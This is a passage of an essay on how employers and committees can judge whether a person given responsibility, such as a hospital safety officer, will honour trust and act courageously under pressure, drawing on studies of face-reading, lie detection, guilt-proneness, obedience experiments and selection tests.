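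People may also give bad news more weight than good news. *Vulnerability or resilience?* reviews research in which negative events, such as news about a local nuclear power plant, affected trust more than positive ones did. This could account for the nine points that were left after full feedback, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because full feedback should then have helped less than it did.

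Good experiences also change some people more than others. In *Childhood maltreatment is associated with distrust and negatively biased emotion processing*, participants became less distrustful after positive feedback, but those who had suffered more maltreatment as children changed less. In the game described in *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, people generally shared more with partners who had repaid them, but lonelier and more paranoid participants gave less than others to the partners who repaid most. According to *When distrust is misplaced, social and democratic bonds weaken*, distrustful people tend to take ambiguous actions as proof that they were right and to overlook signs of goodwill. If so, a suspicious manager may remain suspicious even when she has to delegate.

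### Photographs, video and conversation

Someone who knows how many people honour trust still has to work out which ones will. Rezlescu and colleagues showed that faces strongly affect how much money people hand over in trust games, but that doesn't mean faces are informative about who will honour trust.

Lohse and colleagues had 300 participants play the prisoner's dilemma, then showed each of them photographs of 20 people who had played it in an earlier experiment. The participants guessed whether each person had cooperated, and earned 20 pence for every correct guess. The people in the photographs had neutral expressions, and the participants knew that half of them had cooperated. The participants' guesses were right 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no better than chance.

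Participants correctly identified 53.7% of the cooperators, which was significantly better than chance, and 47.9% of the defectors, which was significantly worse. The better result for cooperators mostly reflects a tendency to answer "cooperator", since participants also gave that answer for 52.1% of the defectors.

A guess based on a photograph should change an estimate of someone's intentions very little. Suppose a committee thinks that 60% of applicants mean well, and that photographs reveal good intentions about as well as they reveal cooperation. If an applicant's photograph looks cooperative, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the applicant means well from 60% to 60.7%.

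There was also little sign that some participants were better judges than others. The best got 16 out of 20 right and the worst got 5, which Lohse and colleagues treat as a considerable difference in ability. But if 300 people each tossed 20 coins, one or two would be expected to get 16 or more heads. The scores as a whole also varied about as much as coin tosses would (a standard deviation of 2.17, against 2.24 for coins), so a manager who believes she is good at reading faces may just have been lucky.

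Participants still tended to agree that feminine-looking women and people with symmetrical faces looked cooperative, and that masculine-looking men did not. None of these features was related to what the people in the photographs had done. Participants who had expected their own partner to cooperate were also more likely to judge that the people in the photographs had cooperated. They recognised more of the cooperators but fewer of the defectors, so their general view of people affected their judgements without making them more accurate.

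Lohse and colleagues asked some participants to answer within five seconds and others to wait at least that long. The quick group scored 51.8% and the slow group 49.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The quick group did better with men's faces (54.1% against 48.5%). This might mean that people lose useful information from their first impressions when they reflect, but it is one comparison among several and needs repeating.

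Seeing someone on video or meeting them seems to help a little. Lohse and colleagues cite several experiments in which people predicted cooperation better than chance after watching silent video clips or meeting someone briefly. They describe the ability as moderate, and suggest that people pick up involuntary movements that a posed photograph doesn't capture. However, *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that chatting with strangers did not enable people to tell who would defect.

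People who judge trustworthiness better than chance may still be right less often than if they had ignored their impressions. Suppose that 80% of partners in a trust game return the money, and that an observer who has met them recognises 60% of the honest ones and 60% of the dishonest ones. She is right 60% of the time, but would be right 80% of the time if she assumed that everyone was honest.

Her impression is still evidence, and whether she should act on it depends on the stakes. If a partner strikes her as dishonest, the chance that he will return the money falls from 80% to about 73%:

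0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

In the US$5 game she breaks even at 50%, so she should still trust him if she is indifferent to risk. If she needed to be 75% sure, because a cheat could do more damage or because she dislikes risk, she should turn him down. A weak impression can change her decision only if her estimate was already close to the level she needs.

### What people say

The best-known estimate of how well people detect lies comes from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. In 2006 they combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether others were lying. These people were right 54% of the time, while guessing would have been right about half the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and recognised 47% of the lies.

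Here too the judges tended to give the favourable answer, and believed 53% of the lies. This tendency is sensible wherever most people tell the truth. In a game that Levine and colleagues used to measure honesty, 72% of participants told their partner the truth although they could have profited from lying. Someone who believed every participant would have been right 72% of the time, compared with about 57% for an average judge in Bond and DePaulo's research.

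People are also bad at choosing someone else to detect lies for them. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical*, 85% of people would give the job to a cynic rather than to someone who thinks well of others, although cynics are worse at identifying liars. In Scientific American's *Can Hopeful Skepticism Replace Harmful Cynicism?*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki explains that cynics, like lawyers defending a case, look only for evidence that people are terrible. A hospital that puts its most suspicious manager on the interview panel may therefore catch fewer applicants who lie.

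Listeners do treat some statements sensibly. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* describes an experiment in which trustees could tell their partners how much money they had given away in an earlier game. Partners trusted those who reported being generous much more than those who admitted being mean or stayed silent, and they trusted the latter two groups about equally. Their distrust of silence was reasonable, since anyone who had been generous had a good reason to mention it. However, a trustee who had been mean could have lied, and the partner would have had trouble noticing.

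### Who honours trust

Personality questionnaires predict trustworthy conduct better than photographs do, though by less than one might hope. Levine and colleagues examined guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel guilty about doing wrong. Unlike guilt, which comes after a wrong act, guilt-proneness tends to keep people from committing it. In one of their questionnaires, people imagine breaking the office photocopier out of frustration and leaving without telling anyone, then rate how likely they would be to feel bad about it.

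In four of the six studies, Levine and colleagues compared people's guilt-proneness with how they treated a partner who had trusted them. The table shows the share of participants who behaved trustworthily in the least and most guilt-prone quarters. Study 1 used two guilt scales, and its figures are for the one that measures feeling bad about one's behaviour.

| Study | Participants | Trustworthy choice | Least guilt-prone | Most guilt-prone | Odds ratio |
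|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | Return US$1.25 out of US$2.50 | 36% | 65% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 139 | Return 3 of 6 lottery tickets | 35% | 54% | 1.43 |
| 3 | 399 | Tell the truth about a jar of coins | 57% | 82% | 1.42 |
| 4 | about 300 | Return half of the lottery tickets | 33% | 52% | 1.34 |

The odds ratio compares someone whose guilt-proneness is one standard deviation above average with someone of average guilt-proneness. In Study 3, participants knew whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even and told a partner, truthfully or not, which it was. The partner could rely on them or pay to check. The odds ratio of 1.42 in this study means that the chance of telling the truth rises from about 72% to about 79%.

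Guilt-proneness clearly makes a difference, but its correlation with trustworthy behaviour in these four studies was only 0.14 to 0.23, so it accounted for about 2% to 5% of the variation. Even in the most guilt-prone quarter of participants in Study 1, a third kept all the money.

Levine and colleagues conclude that guilt-proneness predicts trustworthiness better than the Big Five, the broad traits used in most personality research (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). In Study 3, none of the five was a statistically significant predictor once the analysis included guilt-proneness, which had an odds ratio of 1.38. The advantage over agreeableness was small, however. Taken separately, guilt-proneness had a correlation of 0.16 with telling the truth, compared with 0.15 for agreeableness. The correlation for conscientiousness, which people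 might look for in a safety officer, was only 0.02.

Honesty-humility, a sixth trait that some psychologists add to the Big Five, may also predict trustworthiness. Earlier research linked it to returning money in trust games. But Levine and colleagues cite work from 2015 that found people high in this trait give more money to everyone, whether or not anyone has trusted them, so they regard it as a sign of generosity more than of trustworthiness. They did not measure it in their own six studies, so the claim that guilt-proneness is the better predictor remains untested.

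Study 5 shows that guilt-proneness is different from generosity. Participants learned that a partner with US$20 had passed them either US$2 or all of it, and that the amount passed had then tripled. Guilt-prone participants returned a larger share than others did when the partner had risked everything, but not when the partner had risked only US$2. They seem to respond to being relied on. This is encouraging for a hospital, since a patient under anaesthetic relies completely on the safety officer, but less so if the officer feels equally responsible for not letting the surgeon down.

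Study 6 compared people from the top and bottom thirds in guilt-proneness. Before the game, some read a code of conduct about responsibility to others, and the rest read instructions to look after their own interests. Among the guilt-prone, 86% returned the money after reading the code and 61% after reading the instructions. Among the others, the figures were 63% and 39%. Overall, the reported odds ratios were 1.73 for guilt-proneness and 1.81 for the code of conduct, so what people read mattered about as much as how guilt-prone they were. Because no group read something neutral, it's unclear how much of the difference came from the code and how much from the encouragement to be selfish.

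### Using the trait to choose people

A committee can use guilt-proneness to judge applicants only if it can detect it. The participants in these studies described themselves in questionnaires and had no reason to lie, because nothing depended on their answers. A job applicant, however, has a strong reason to say that she would feel terrible about doing something wrong at work. Levine and colleagues accept that untrustworthy people might imitate guilt-proneness, and did not test whether observers can recognise it.

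Strangers probably can't judge how prone someone is to guilt, because the questionnaires mostly ask about wrongs that nobody else knows of, and an interviewer rarely sees how someone behaves when unobserved. Former colleagues may have seen more. They might remember that a candidate stayed late to correct a mistake she had made that nobody else had noticed, which is the kind of behaviour one of the guilt scales asks about.

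It is also uncertain how far these games apply to serious responsibilities. *Trust Games and Beyond* finds mixed evidence on whether behaviour in a trust game reflects a stable trait or only a reaction to the situation. In Study 1, Levine and colleagues also asked participants how reliably they would repay loans, keep promises and give honest information. The answers had a correlation of only 0.23 with whether participants returned US$1.25. Either participants overstated their reliability, or returning US$1.25 is a weak predictor of whether someone repays loans and keeps promises.

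Small stakes could make people look either less or more trustworthy than they are. Someone who keeps US$1.25 because she thinks of it as a game in which nobody gets hurt may still be scrupulous with a hospital's drugs cupboard, while someone who returns it because she gives up so little may steal when she could get US$100,000. Study 5 is slightly reassuring, because guilt-proneness predicted behaviour when participants had US$60 to divide but not when they had US$6. But the partner had also risked more in the US$60 version, so the larger temptation may not explain the difference, and only a quarter of the participants were paid according to their decisions.

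## Courage under pressure and why it is hard to foresee

A hospital that has correctly judged an officer's honesty and goodwill still doesn't know whether she will stop an operation over a surgeon's objection, and she may not know either.

### What counts as courage

Physical courage is a willingness to risk injury or death, as when someone jumps into deep water to save a stranger. Moral courage is standing up for a moral principle at some risk to oneself. *Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues, 2023) studies it in bystanders who step in to prevent, stop or put right somebody else's wrongdoing. The two kinds overlap. If a passenger tells a man on a train to stop harassing someone, the other passengers may laugh at her and the man may hit her. The safety officer mainly risks her career and her colleagues' goodwill.

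Researchers disagree about what else courage requires. *Dual-process model of courage* (Chowkase, Parra-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely accepted definition that Rate and colleagues drew in 2007 from ordinary people's ideas of courage. By that definition, a courageous act is intentional, follows deliberation, carries a substantial risk, serves a worthy purpose, and is done despite fear. In later work, Rate treated only intention, risk and a worthy purpose as necessary.

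He was probably right to drop fear. A hiker who walks along a cliff edge in fog, unaware of the drop, isn't brave, but that shows only that courage requires knowing about the danger, not that it requires fear. Suppose two officers each stop a surgeon who they know can damage their careers, and one trembles while the other stays calm. Some people would admire the trembling officer more, but the hospital has reason to prefer the calm one, who will probably find it easier to do again. If courage did require fear, an AI system that resisted threats without feeling anything could not be courageous.

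Whether courage requires a worthy purpose is harder to settle. A terrorist who risks his life for a cause seems to have something in common with a rescuer, and some psychologists say he shows "bad courage". Chowkase and colleagues object that without a noble goal in the definition, people could justify evil acts as courageous. This is a good reason to be careful with praise, but it doesn't show that the terrorist and the rescuer overcome danger in different ways. They accept that their own model of how people come to act may apply to both. People also disagree about which purposes are worthy. Many now regard Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in 1955 as a model of courage, but some people at the time thought it foolish or wrong.

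Someone choosing a trustee can avoid much of this dispute, because the responsibility already defines what the trustee ought to do. The hospital can ask whether the officer would keep doing it even if she suffered for it, and judge her goodwill separately.

### From noticing to acting

Psychologists often explain courageous acts as a series of steps adapted from Latané and Darley's 1970 model of why bystanders help. Suppose the consent form names the patient's right leg but the surgeon has marked the left. The officer must notice the mismatch, understand that it matters, and regard it as her business even though the anaesthetist could also speak up. She must then believe she can do something effective, decide that the risk to herself is worth taking, and speak. She may stop at any step. Chowkase and colleagues add that the consequences of acting influence the next decision, so an officer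 reprimanded for a false alarm in March may hesitate in April.

Some invented figures show why a person's courage is hard to judge from her separate qualities. If an officer has a 90% chance of getting through each of the five steps once she has reached it, she will stop the operation only 59% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

A committee that examined her on any one step would find little wrong. If a frightening surgeon reduced her chance of accepting the risk to 50%, her chance of completing all the steps would fall to about 33%, although she would be no less observant or well-meaning.

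Goodwill may help mostly with the first step. In *Self-regulatory processes in the appraisal of moral courage situations*, people in two samples read six descriptions of situations that called for moral courage. Those who valued benevolence and the welfare of people in general were more likely to recognize that someone was violating a norm. But the officer could recognize a violation and still be afraid of the surgeon.

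Baumert and colleagues tested the steps in daily life. They asked 1,108 people in Germany to report any wrongdoing they witnessed over a week. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Researchers uncover the hidden drivers of everyday moral courage* that participants were prompted every morning and evening. Of the participants, 678 reported 1,965 incidents and said they had intervened in 32% of them. An earlier study of German students found a rate of just under 15%.

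Participants also described what they had thought and felt. Baumert and colleagues tested seven possible influences on intervention, first one at a time and then with the others held constant. Feeling responsible and believing one could do something effective predicted intervention in both tests. The severity of the wrong, uncertainty about it, perceived risk, anger and fear each predicted it in only one.

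These results could partly reflect hindsight, since someone who has just confronted a queue-jumper may remember having felt responsible and capable all along. But experiments also support a role for responsibility. Baumert and colleagues cite field experiments in which people were more likely to intervene against a theft after researchers got them to make a commitment. A hospital may therefore make its officer braver by telling her plainly that stopping the operation is her job, and figures for bystanders may underestimate how likely she is to intervene.

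### An unethical request in Amsterdam

Researchers rarely see who resists an authority and who reports one. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) gave 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam the chance to do either.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome that had completely isolated six people, leaving them unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data. He said he wanted to repeat the experiment with students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and that a university committee was still deciding whether to allow it. He asked the student to write a message persuading the friends she had named to take part.

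He left her alone for three minutes to think. He then took her to a second room and told her to be enthusiastic, to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and not to mention any ill effects. The room had a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the research to the committee anonymously. He left her there for seven minutes.

Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the experimenter. Bocchiaro and colleagues also described the situation in detail to 138 other students at the same university and asked what they would do and what the average student there would do.

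| | Obey | Refuse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Forecast for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Actual conduct | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Of the 14 students who reported the experimenter, nine had first written the message he asked for, so 123 students in all (83%) complied. An anonymous report after the event can do some good in a university, where a committee has time to stop the research, but it can't help a patient whose surgeon is about to cut into the wrong leg.

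Resistance should have been fairly easy. The students could leave without penalty, they were alone when they decided, and the people at risk were their friends. Some may have thought the message harmless because the committee could still forbid the experiment. Others may never have considered reporting the experiment. The experimenter noticed that students who refused usually made up their minds in the first room and then took little interest in their surroundings, so they may have paid no attention to the forms. It would be wrong to blame the low reporting rate entirely on cowardice.

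The forecasts reveal little about who would resist. In the comparison group, 96.4% said they would refuse or report, but only 23.5% of those in the experiment did. Even if everyone who would resist says so, a student who says she would resist has only a 24.4% chance of doing it (0.235 / 0.964), compared with 23.5% for students overall. A hospital would probably learn about as little by asking applicants whether they would stand up to a surgeon.

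Personality questionnaires did no better. Bocchiaro and colleagues measured six broad traits, including honesty-humility and conscientiousness, and how far students cared about other people's gains as well as their own. None of these differed significantly between the students who obeyed, refused and reported. But the groups that refused and reported were small, and Bocchiaro and colleagues warn against firm conclusions, saying that more than 250 participants would have made the test more sensitive. With 149 people, even a simple test would detect correlations like those Levine and colleagues found for guilt-proneness (0.14 to 0.23) only about 40% to 80% of the time. A strong link between these traits and resistance is therefore unlikely, but the Amsterdam experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

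### Knowing about Milgram

Bocchiaro and colleagues modelled their experiment on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, which he began publishing in 1963. Milgram's volunteers played a teacher who had to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks, but the volunteers didn't know this. After 300 volts, he stopped answering. If a volunteer objected, the experimenter told them to go on, up to four times and more firmly each time. In the first study, 65% of the volunteers pressed the last switch.

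People who read a description of this experiment expect very few participants to go that far. *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm* explains this as an attribution error, in which people imagine how wicked someone would have to be to press the last switch and overlook how the situation affects ordinary people.

If people mispredict obedience only because they don't know the situation, telling them the result should correct their predictions. Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, tested this with 414 adults online. Participants read an account of the experiment that put them in the teacher's place, and predicted when they and the average person would stop. Half first learned that 65% of the original volunteers had continued to the maximum shock.

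ScienceBlog's *Most People Think They'd Resist Authority* reports that participants expected to stop at about the seventh switch (105 volts) and thought the average person would stop at about the twelfth (180 volts). Those who learned of the 65% figure changed their forecasts for other people but not, to a significant degree, for themselves. About a third had already heard of Milgram's work, which also made practically no difference to their forecasts for themselves.

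Even the forecasts for others were far too low. If 65% of people reach switch 30, the average stopping point must be at least 19.5 (0.65 × 30), even if everyone else refuses to press a single switch. After hearing the 65% figure, the 200 people as a group should have raised their forecasts for themselves, because although any one of them might have good reason to think she belonged to the other 35%, they could not all have such a reason.

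The wording of the scenario may have exaggerated the error. The scenario, reproduced in *Basic Instructions for Participants*, describes readers as beginning to feel uncomfortable, saying that they want to stop, and refusing again when the experimenter insists. Readers then predict when they would end the study. They may well expect to stop early because the story has already described them as refusing several times. Still, the Amsterdam students were even less accurate when they predicted their response to a different request, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole error.

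ScienceBlog also reports that conscientious participants expected to obey less than other participants expected to, whereas in earlier experiments under real pressure, conscientious people obeyed more. A candidate who takes pride in doing her job properly may be thinking of the patient when she predicts what she would do, but in the operating theatre she may obey the surgeon out of habit.

### When people behave better than they forecast

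In one kind of experiment, people expect to behave worse than they do. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students in Toronto 15 tedious sums and promised US$5 or its Canadian equivalent for getting at least ten right. The experimenter told them that a software fault made the space bar reveal the answer, and they believed nobody would know if they pressed it. They cheated on an average of 0.96 sums. Other students, who saw the same sums but only said whether they would cheat on each one, predicted an average of 4.82.

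The comparison involved only 39 people, but the finding has held up well. *Revisiting the moral forecasting error* (Bø and Sjåstad, 2024) repeated the experiment online with 1,839 Canadians and then with 1,381 Americans. In both countries people forecast much more cheating than occurred, with differences of 0.69 and 0.72 standard deviations. The difference between forecast and conduct almost vanished in another test of honesty, called the mind game. An attempt to correct people's forecasts in the American experiment had practically no effect.

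Self-flattery explains part of the pattern. Bø and Sjåstad's participants expected other people to cheat much more than they themselves would, and the Amsterdam students expected others to obey more than they would. People seem to rank themselves above others whether their forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic. But self-flattery alone can't explain the forecasts, because it would have led people to predict too little cheating, and they predicted too much.

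Teper and colleagues propose that people can't foresee how strongly they will feel. Someone who calmly imagines cheating doesn't feel the guilt or nervousness that would stop her, and someone who calmly imagines defying an experimenter doesn't feel the fear or embarrassment that would keep her obedient. Some physical evidence supports this. Students who had the chance to cheat showed stronger bodily reactions than the forecasters and, on two of the three measures, than students who did the sums with no chance to cheat. These reactions statistically accounted for much of the difference between predicted and actual behavior, though the sample was small.

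This explanation is hard to apply to other situations. Teper and colleagues say that emotion sometimes makes people behave better and sometimes worse, so predicting the direction of the error requires knowing which emotion will be strongest. The explanation also doesn't readily account for the mind game, where one might expect cheating for gain to arouse guilt too.

People may also overestimate how often they will depart from the course a situation lays out for them. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* mentions a similar idea among the explanations of Milgram's results, that people tend to continue an activity once they have begun it. Students in Amsterdam had to break off from the task to behave well, while those in Toronto had to break off from their sums and press a key to behave badly. In both places, people took the unusual step less often than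 forecasters predicted. The forecasters may have overestimated because the researchers' questions drew their attention to that step, whereas the people in the experiments were busy with something else.

This would also explain the mind game result if the game followed the usual version, in which a player makes a private guess and then reports whether it was right. An honest report and a false one take the same effort, so neither is a departure. Researchers could test the idea by making the answers to the sums appear automatically unless the participant presses a key to hide them. If the idea is correct, people should then cheat more than they forecast.

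The experiments suggest that an applicant to the hospital may underestimate how honestly she would behave around an unwatched drugs cupboard and overestimate how readily she would challenge a surgeon who shouts. In a busy theatre the operation goes ahead unless she interrupts it, and people overestimate how likely they are to take that kind of step.

### Character and circumstances

Situationists argue that circumstances predict what people do much better than character does, and Milgram's results are among their best evidence. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of his experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the last switch. It found that eight features affected the rate, including how firm, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey, and how close the volunteer was to the experimenter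 and to the supposed victim. Obedience was lower when the victim was in the same room and when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. An operating theatre favours obedience on both counts, because the surgeon stands a metre away and the patient is unconscious.

In later experiments, participants have obeyed more often than most people expect, and personality has had only a weak effect. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a replication by Jerry Burger in which 70% of participants continued past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. Empathy and the desire for control had little or no effect. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed her orders in experiments that included giving real shocks to another person.

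Still, circumstances cannot explain everything. Every student in Amsterdam met the same experimenter and heard the same request, yet 114 simply complied and 35 did not. Something about the students must explain the difference, even if it was only their mood that day or whether they noticed the forms. The situationist's best reply is that such differences are too short-lived to count as character.

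How people interpret a situation also affects whether they resist pressure. In *Shock treatment*, a restaging of Milgram's experiment, participants went further the more they identified with the experimenter rather than the learner. Nearly all of them refused to go on when the experimenter told them they had no choice, which was the instruction most like an order. So those who kept going may have done so more because they supported the experimenter's project than because they were submitting to him.

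Defenders of character also point out that a single act is a poor test of it. Baumert and colleagues draw on an argument that Seymour Epstein made in 1979. What someone does on one occasion depends on many accidents, such as how tired she is, but these tend to cancel out over many occasions. Suppose that the correlation between how courageously people act on any one occasion and on any other is 0.2. The average of *k* earlier occasions then predicts the next one with a correlation of

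0.2 × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.2).

The average of ten occasions predicts a single new occasion with a correlation of about 0.38, and however long the record is, that correlation can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. But the average of ten occasions predicts the average of another ten with a correlation of about 0.71. Epstein's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who says that character doesn't exist, but it is less useful to a hospital. The hospital can learn a good deal from a long record about how an officer will handle a year of disagreements, but much less about what she will do on the one night when the surgeon has marked the wrong leg.

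Researchers may also have been measuring the wrong traits. Broad traits such as agreeableness cover many habits that have nothing to do with courage. Baumert and colleagues instead chose traits linked to particular steps in the process. People with high self-efficacy, a general belief that they can deal with difficulties, intervened more often because they were more likely to think they could do something about the wrong. People inclined to moral disengagement, the habit of excusing conduct that goes against one's own principles, intervened less often because they felt less responsible. Both links held when the analysis accounted for the other traits. Neither a general tendency to notice moral issues nor a general dislike of risk predicted intervention.

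Those two traits did matter in a study of more dangerous acts. *Personality Characteristics of Morally Courageous Individuals* (Baumert, Sckopke and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups, 54 people who had won public awards for moral courage and 48 who had put themselves forward as having shown it, with 323 similar people who said they never had. The courageous groups paid more attention to moral issues and avoided risk less. They were also more extraverted, more prone to anger and less socially anxious, and they cared less about loyalty and authority. A dislike of risk may have little effect on whether someone tells a neighbour to stop littering, but a large effect on whether she speaks up when she might lose her job. But the researchers measured these traits after the courageous acts, and winning an award for standing up to people could make someone less anxious about what others think.

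Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) found similar evidence among people at work. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, they analysed a survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, they compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had not reported it. Employees who cared more about fairness to people outside the organisation were more likely to have reported it, and those who cared more about loyalty to the organisation were less likely. These concerns predicted reporting even after the analysis allowed for circumstances such as how well the organisation had told staff where to report wrongdoing.

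In this comparison, 57% had reported what they saw, a far higher rate than in Amsterdam. The survey relied on people's own accounts, and telling an immediate supervisor counted as a report. People may also have adjusted their stated values to fit what they had done. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of situationism, according to which a person's values should make almost no difference.

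### What remains predictable about one person

Predicting how many people will resist a given kind of pressure is easier than predicting which of them will. If a hospital knew how often officers had stopped surgeons in its own theatres, it would have a better starting estimate of whether an applicant would do so than the applicant could give. It could then adjust that estimate for what it knows about her.

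Some qualities that employers usually like deserve less weight in judging courage under pressure. A reference that calls a nurse loyal, conscientious and respectful of authority may describe someone who would find it unusually hard to contradict a surgeon. It is more encouraging if former colleagues say that she treats problems as hers to solve, believes she can solve them, and doesn't much mind when people are cross with her. None of this is strong evidence by itself, and most of the research behind it relies on self-reports.

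What she did under similar pressure is likely to be better evidence. Suppose that 24% of applicants would stop a surgeon who objected. Suppose also that 40% of those applicants have already stood up to a senior colleague at some cost to themselves, compared with 5% of the others. If the hospital confirms that an applicant has done so, Bayes' rule raises the chance that she would stop the surgeon from 24% to about 72%:

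0.24 × 0.4 / (0.24 × 0.4 + 0.76 × 0.05) ≈ 0.72.

That still leaves more than one chance in four that she would give way. On these figures, 60% of the applicants who would stop the surgeon have no such episode in their past, which is one reason some employers who recruit for dangerous work put applicants under staged pressure.

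## How organisations test people before giving them responsibility

An employer that doesn't want to rely on references and first impressions can ask applicants prepared questions, give them a questionnaire, watch them in a staged task, ask people who trained with them, or investigate their past. Researchers check these methods by comparing applicants' results with what they later do in the job.

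### What a correlation buys

The usual measure of a selection method is its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later conduct. A method with a validity of 0 is no better than a lottery, and one with a validity of 1 would rank applicants in exactly the right order. A validity of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in conduct, and a validity of 0.4 for 16%.

Those percentages understate how useful a test is. Suppose a hospital hires 20 people out of 100, and half of the applicants would do the job well. If it chose at random, about 10 of the 20 would do well. If it hired the 20 highest scorers on a test with a validity of 0.3, about 13 would do well (assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve). With a validity of 0.4, about 15 would, and the other five or so would do the job badly.

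A validity figure also depends on how researchers measure conduct, and they often use supervisors' ratings. Such ratings could be seriously misleading for a night safety officer. If the hospital asked surgeons to rate its officers, some might give the highest marks to one who had never stopped them.

### Interviews and a dispute about corrections

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score the answers against a standard agreed in advance. This makes interviewers less likely to be swayed by a pleasant manner or an honest-looking face. According to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, recent research suggests that structured interviews may predict job performance better than any other method, including intelligence tests.

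That research is a re-examination of earlier findings by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. It concerns a correction that psychologists make because they can't observe everyone who applied. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will all be similar, and the correlation between score and performance among them will be lower than it would have been among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation among employees, and *U* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees, a standard estimate of the correlation among applicants is

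*r* × *U* / √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1)).

With an observed correlation of 0.25 and a *U* of 1.5, the estimate is 0.36. With a *U* of 1.1 it is only 0.27.

The correction makes sense when a firm used the test to choose its employees. In many studies, however, researchers gave the test to existing employees. Sackett and colleagues argue that in these concurrent studies *U* is probably close to 1, so researchers should not correct for range restriction unless they have good evidence of it. They conclude that selection methods are still useful but considerably less valid than psychologists had thought.

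*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes this advice. The objection has some merit because a firm that never used the test may have hired people on something related to it, such as school grades, and its worst employees may have left. But the dispute matters more to psychologists than to a hospital. If the hospital hires 20 out of 100 people, a validity of 0.36 rather than 0.27 means about one more good appointment.

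A more serious weakness of using interviews to choose a safety officer is that interviewers hear only what applicants say. Even in a structured interview, applicants' forecasts of their own courage would be no more useful than the Amsterdam students' forecasts were. An interviewer would do better to ask when the applicant last contradicted a senior colleague, what happened next and who else was there, and then to call that person.

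### Integrity tests

An integrity test is a questionnaire for identifying applicants who are likely to steal, stay away from work or break rules. Some tests ask directly about theft, and others ask about traits such as dependability. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993), an early review, combined 665 correlations and estimated that the tests had a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. It found that the tests also predicted theft, disciplinary problems and absenteeism.

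Many studies of integrity tests come from the companies that sell them, and some of these companies' data are unpublished. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) therefore set stricter standards for including studies in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They analysed 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers, and found that publishers reported higher validity than independent researchers. When critics objected that the analysis left out too much evidence, Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review met their criteria.

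The gap could arise without anyone falsifying data. Suppose a test has a true validity of 0.2 and its publisher runs many studies of it, each with 50 employees. If the publisher releases only the statistically significant results, those results will have an average validity of about 0.36. But critics of the 2012 analysis pointed out that the gap doesn't prove bias. Publishers may know better which jobs their tests suit, for example. The critics also complained that the analysis had counted some questionnaires that weren't really integrity tests.

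*On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (Sackett and Schmitt, 2012) compared the two reviews by focusing on studies that tested real applicants, followed them over time and didn't rely on self-reports of behaviour. These are the right studies to look at, because applicants have more reason than employees to give flattering answers. Also, if researchers measure theft by asking people whether they have stolen, those who have will give the same answer on the test and afterwards, whether they are frank or lying, so the test will seem to predict theft when it partly measures frankness.

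The two sides agree that integrity tests are somewhat related to misconduct in general. The technical report *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* found that they predict disruptive behaviour as a whole better than they predict theft alone. Thieves are also hard to screen out because they are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 applicants would steal, and a test has a correlation of 0.3 with the inclination to do so. If the employer rejects the 200 applicants with the worst scores, it will turn away about 20 thieves and 180 honest people. About 30 of the 800 people it hires will still be thieves, which is 3.8%, compared with 5% of all applicants.

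### Three days at Station S

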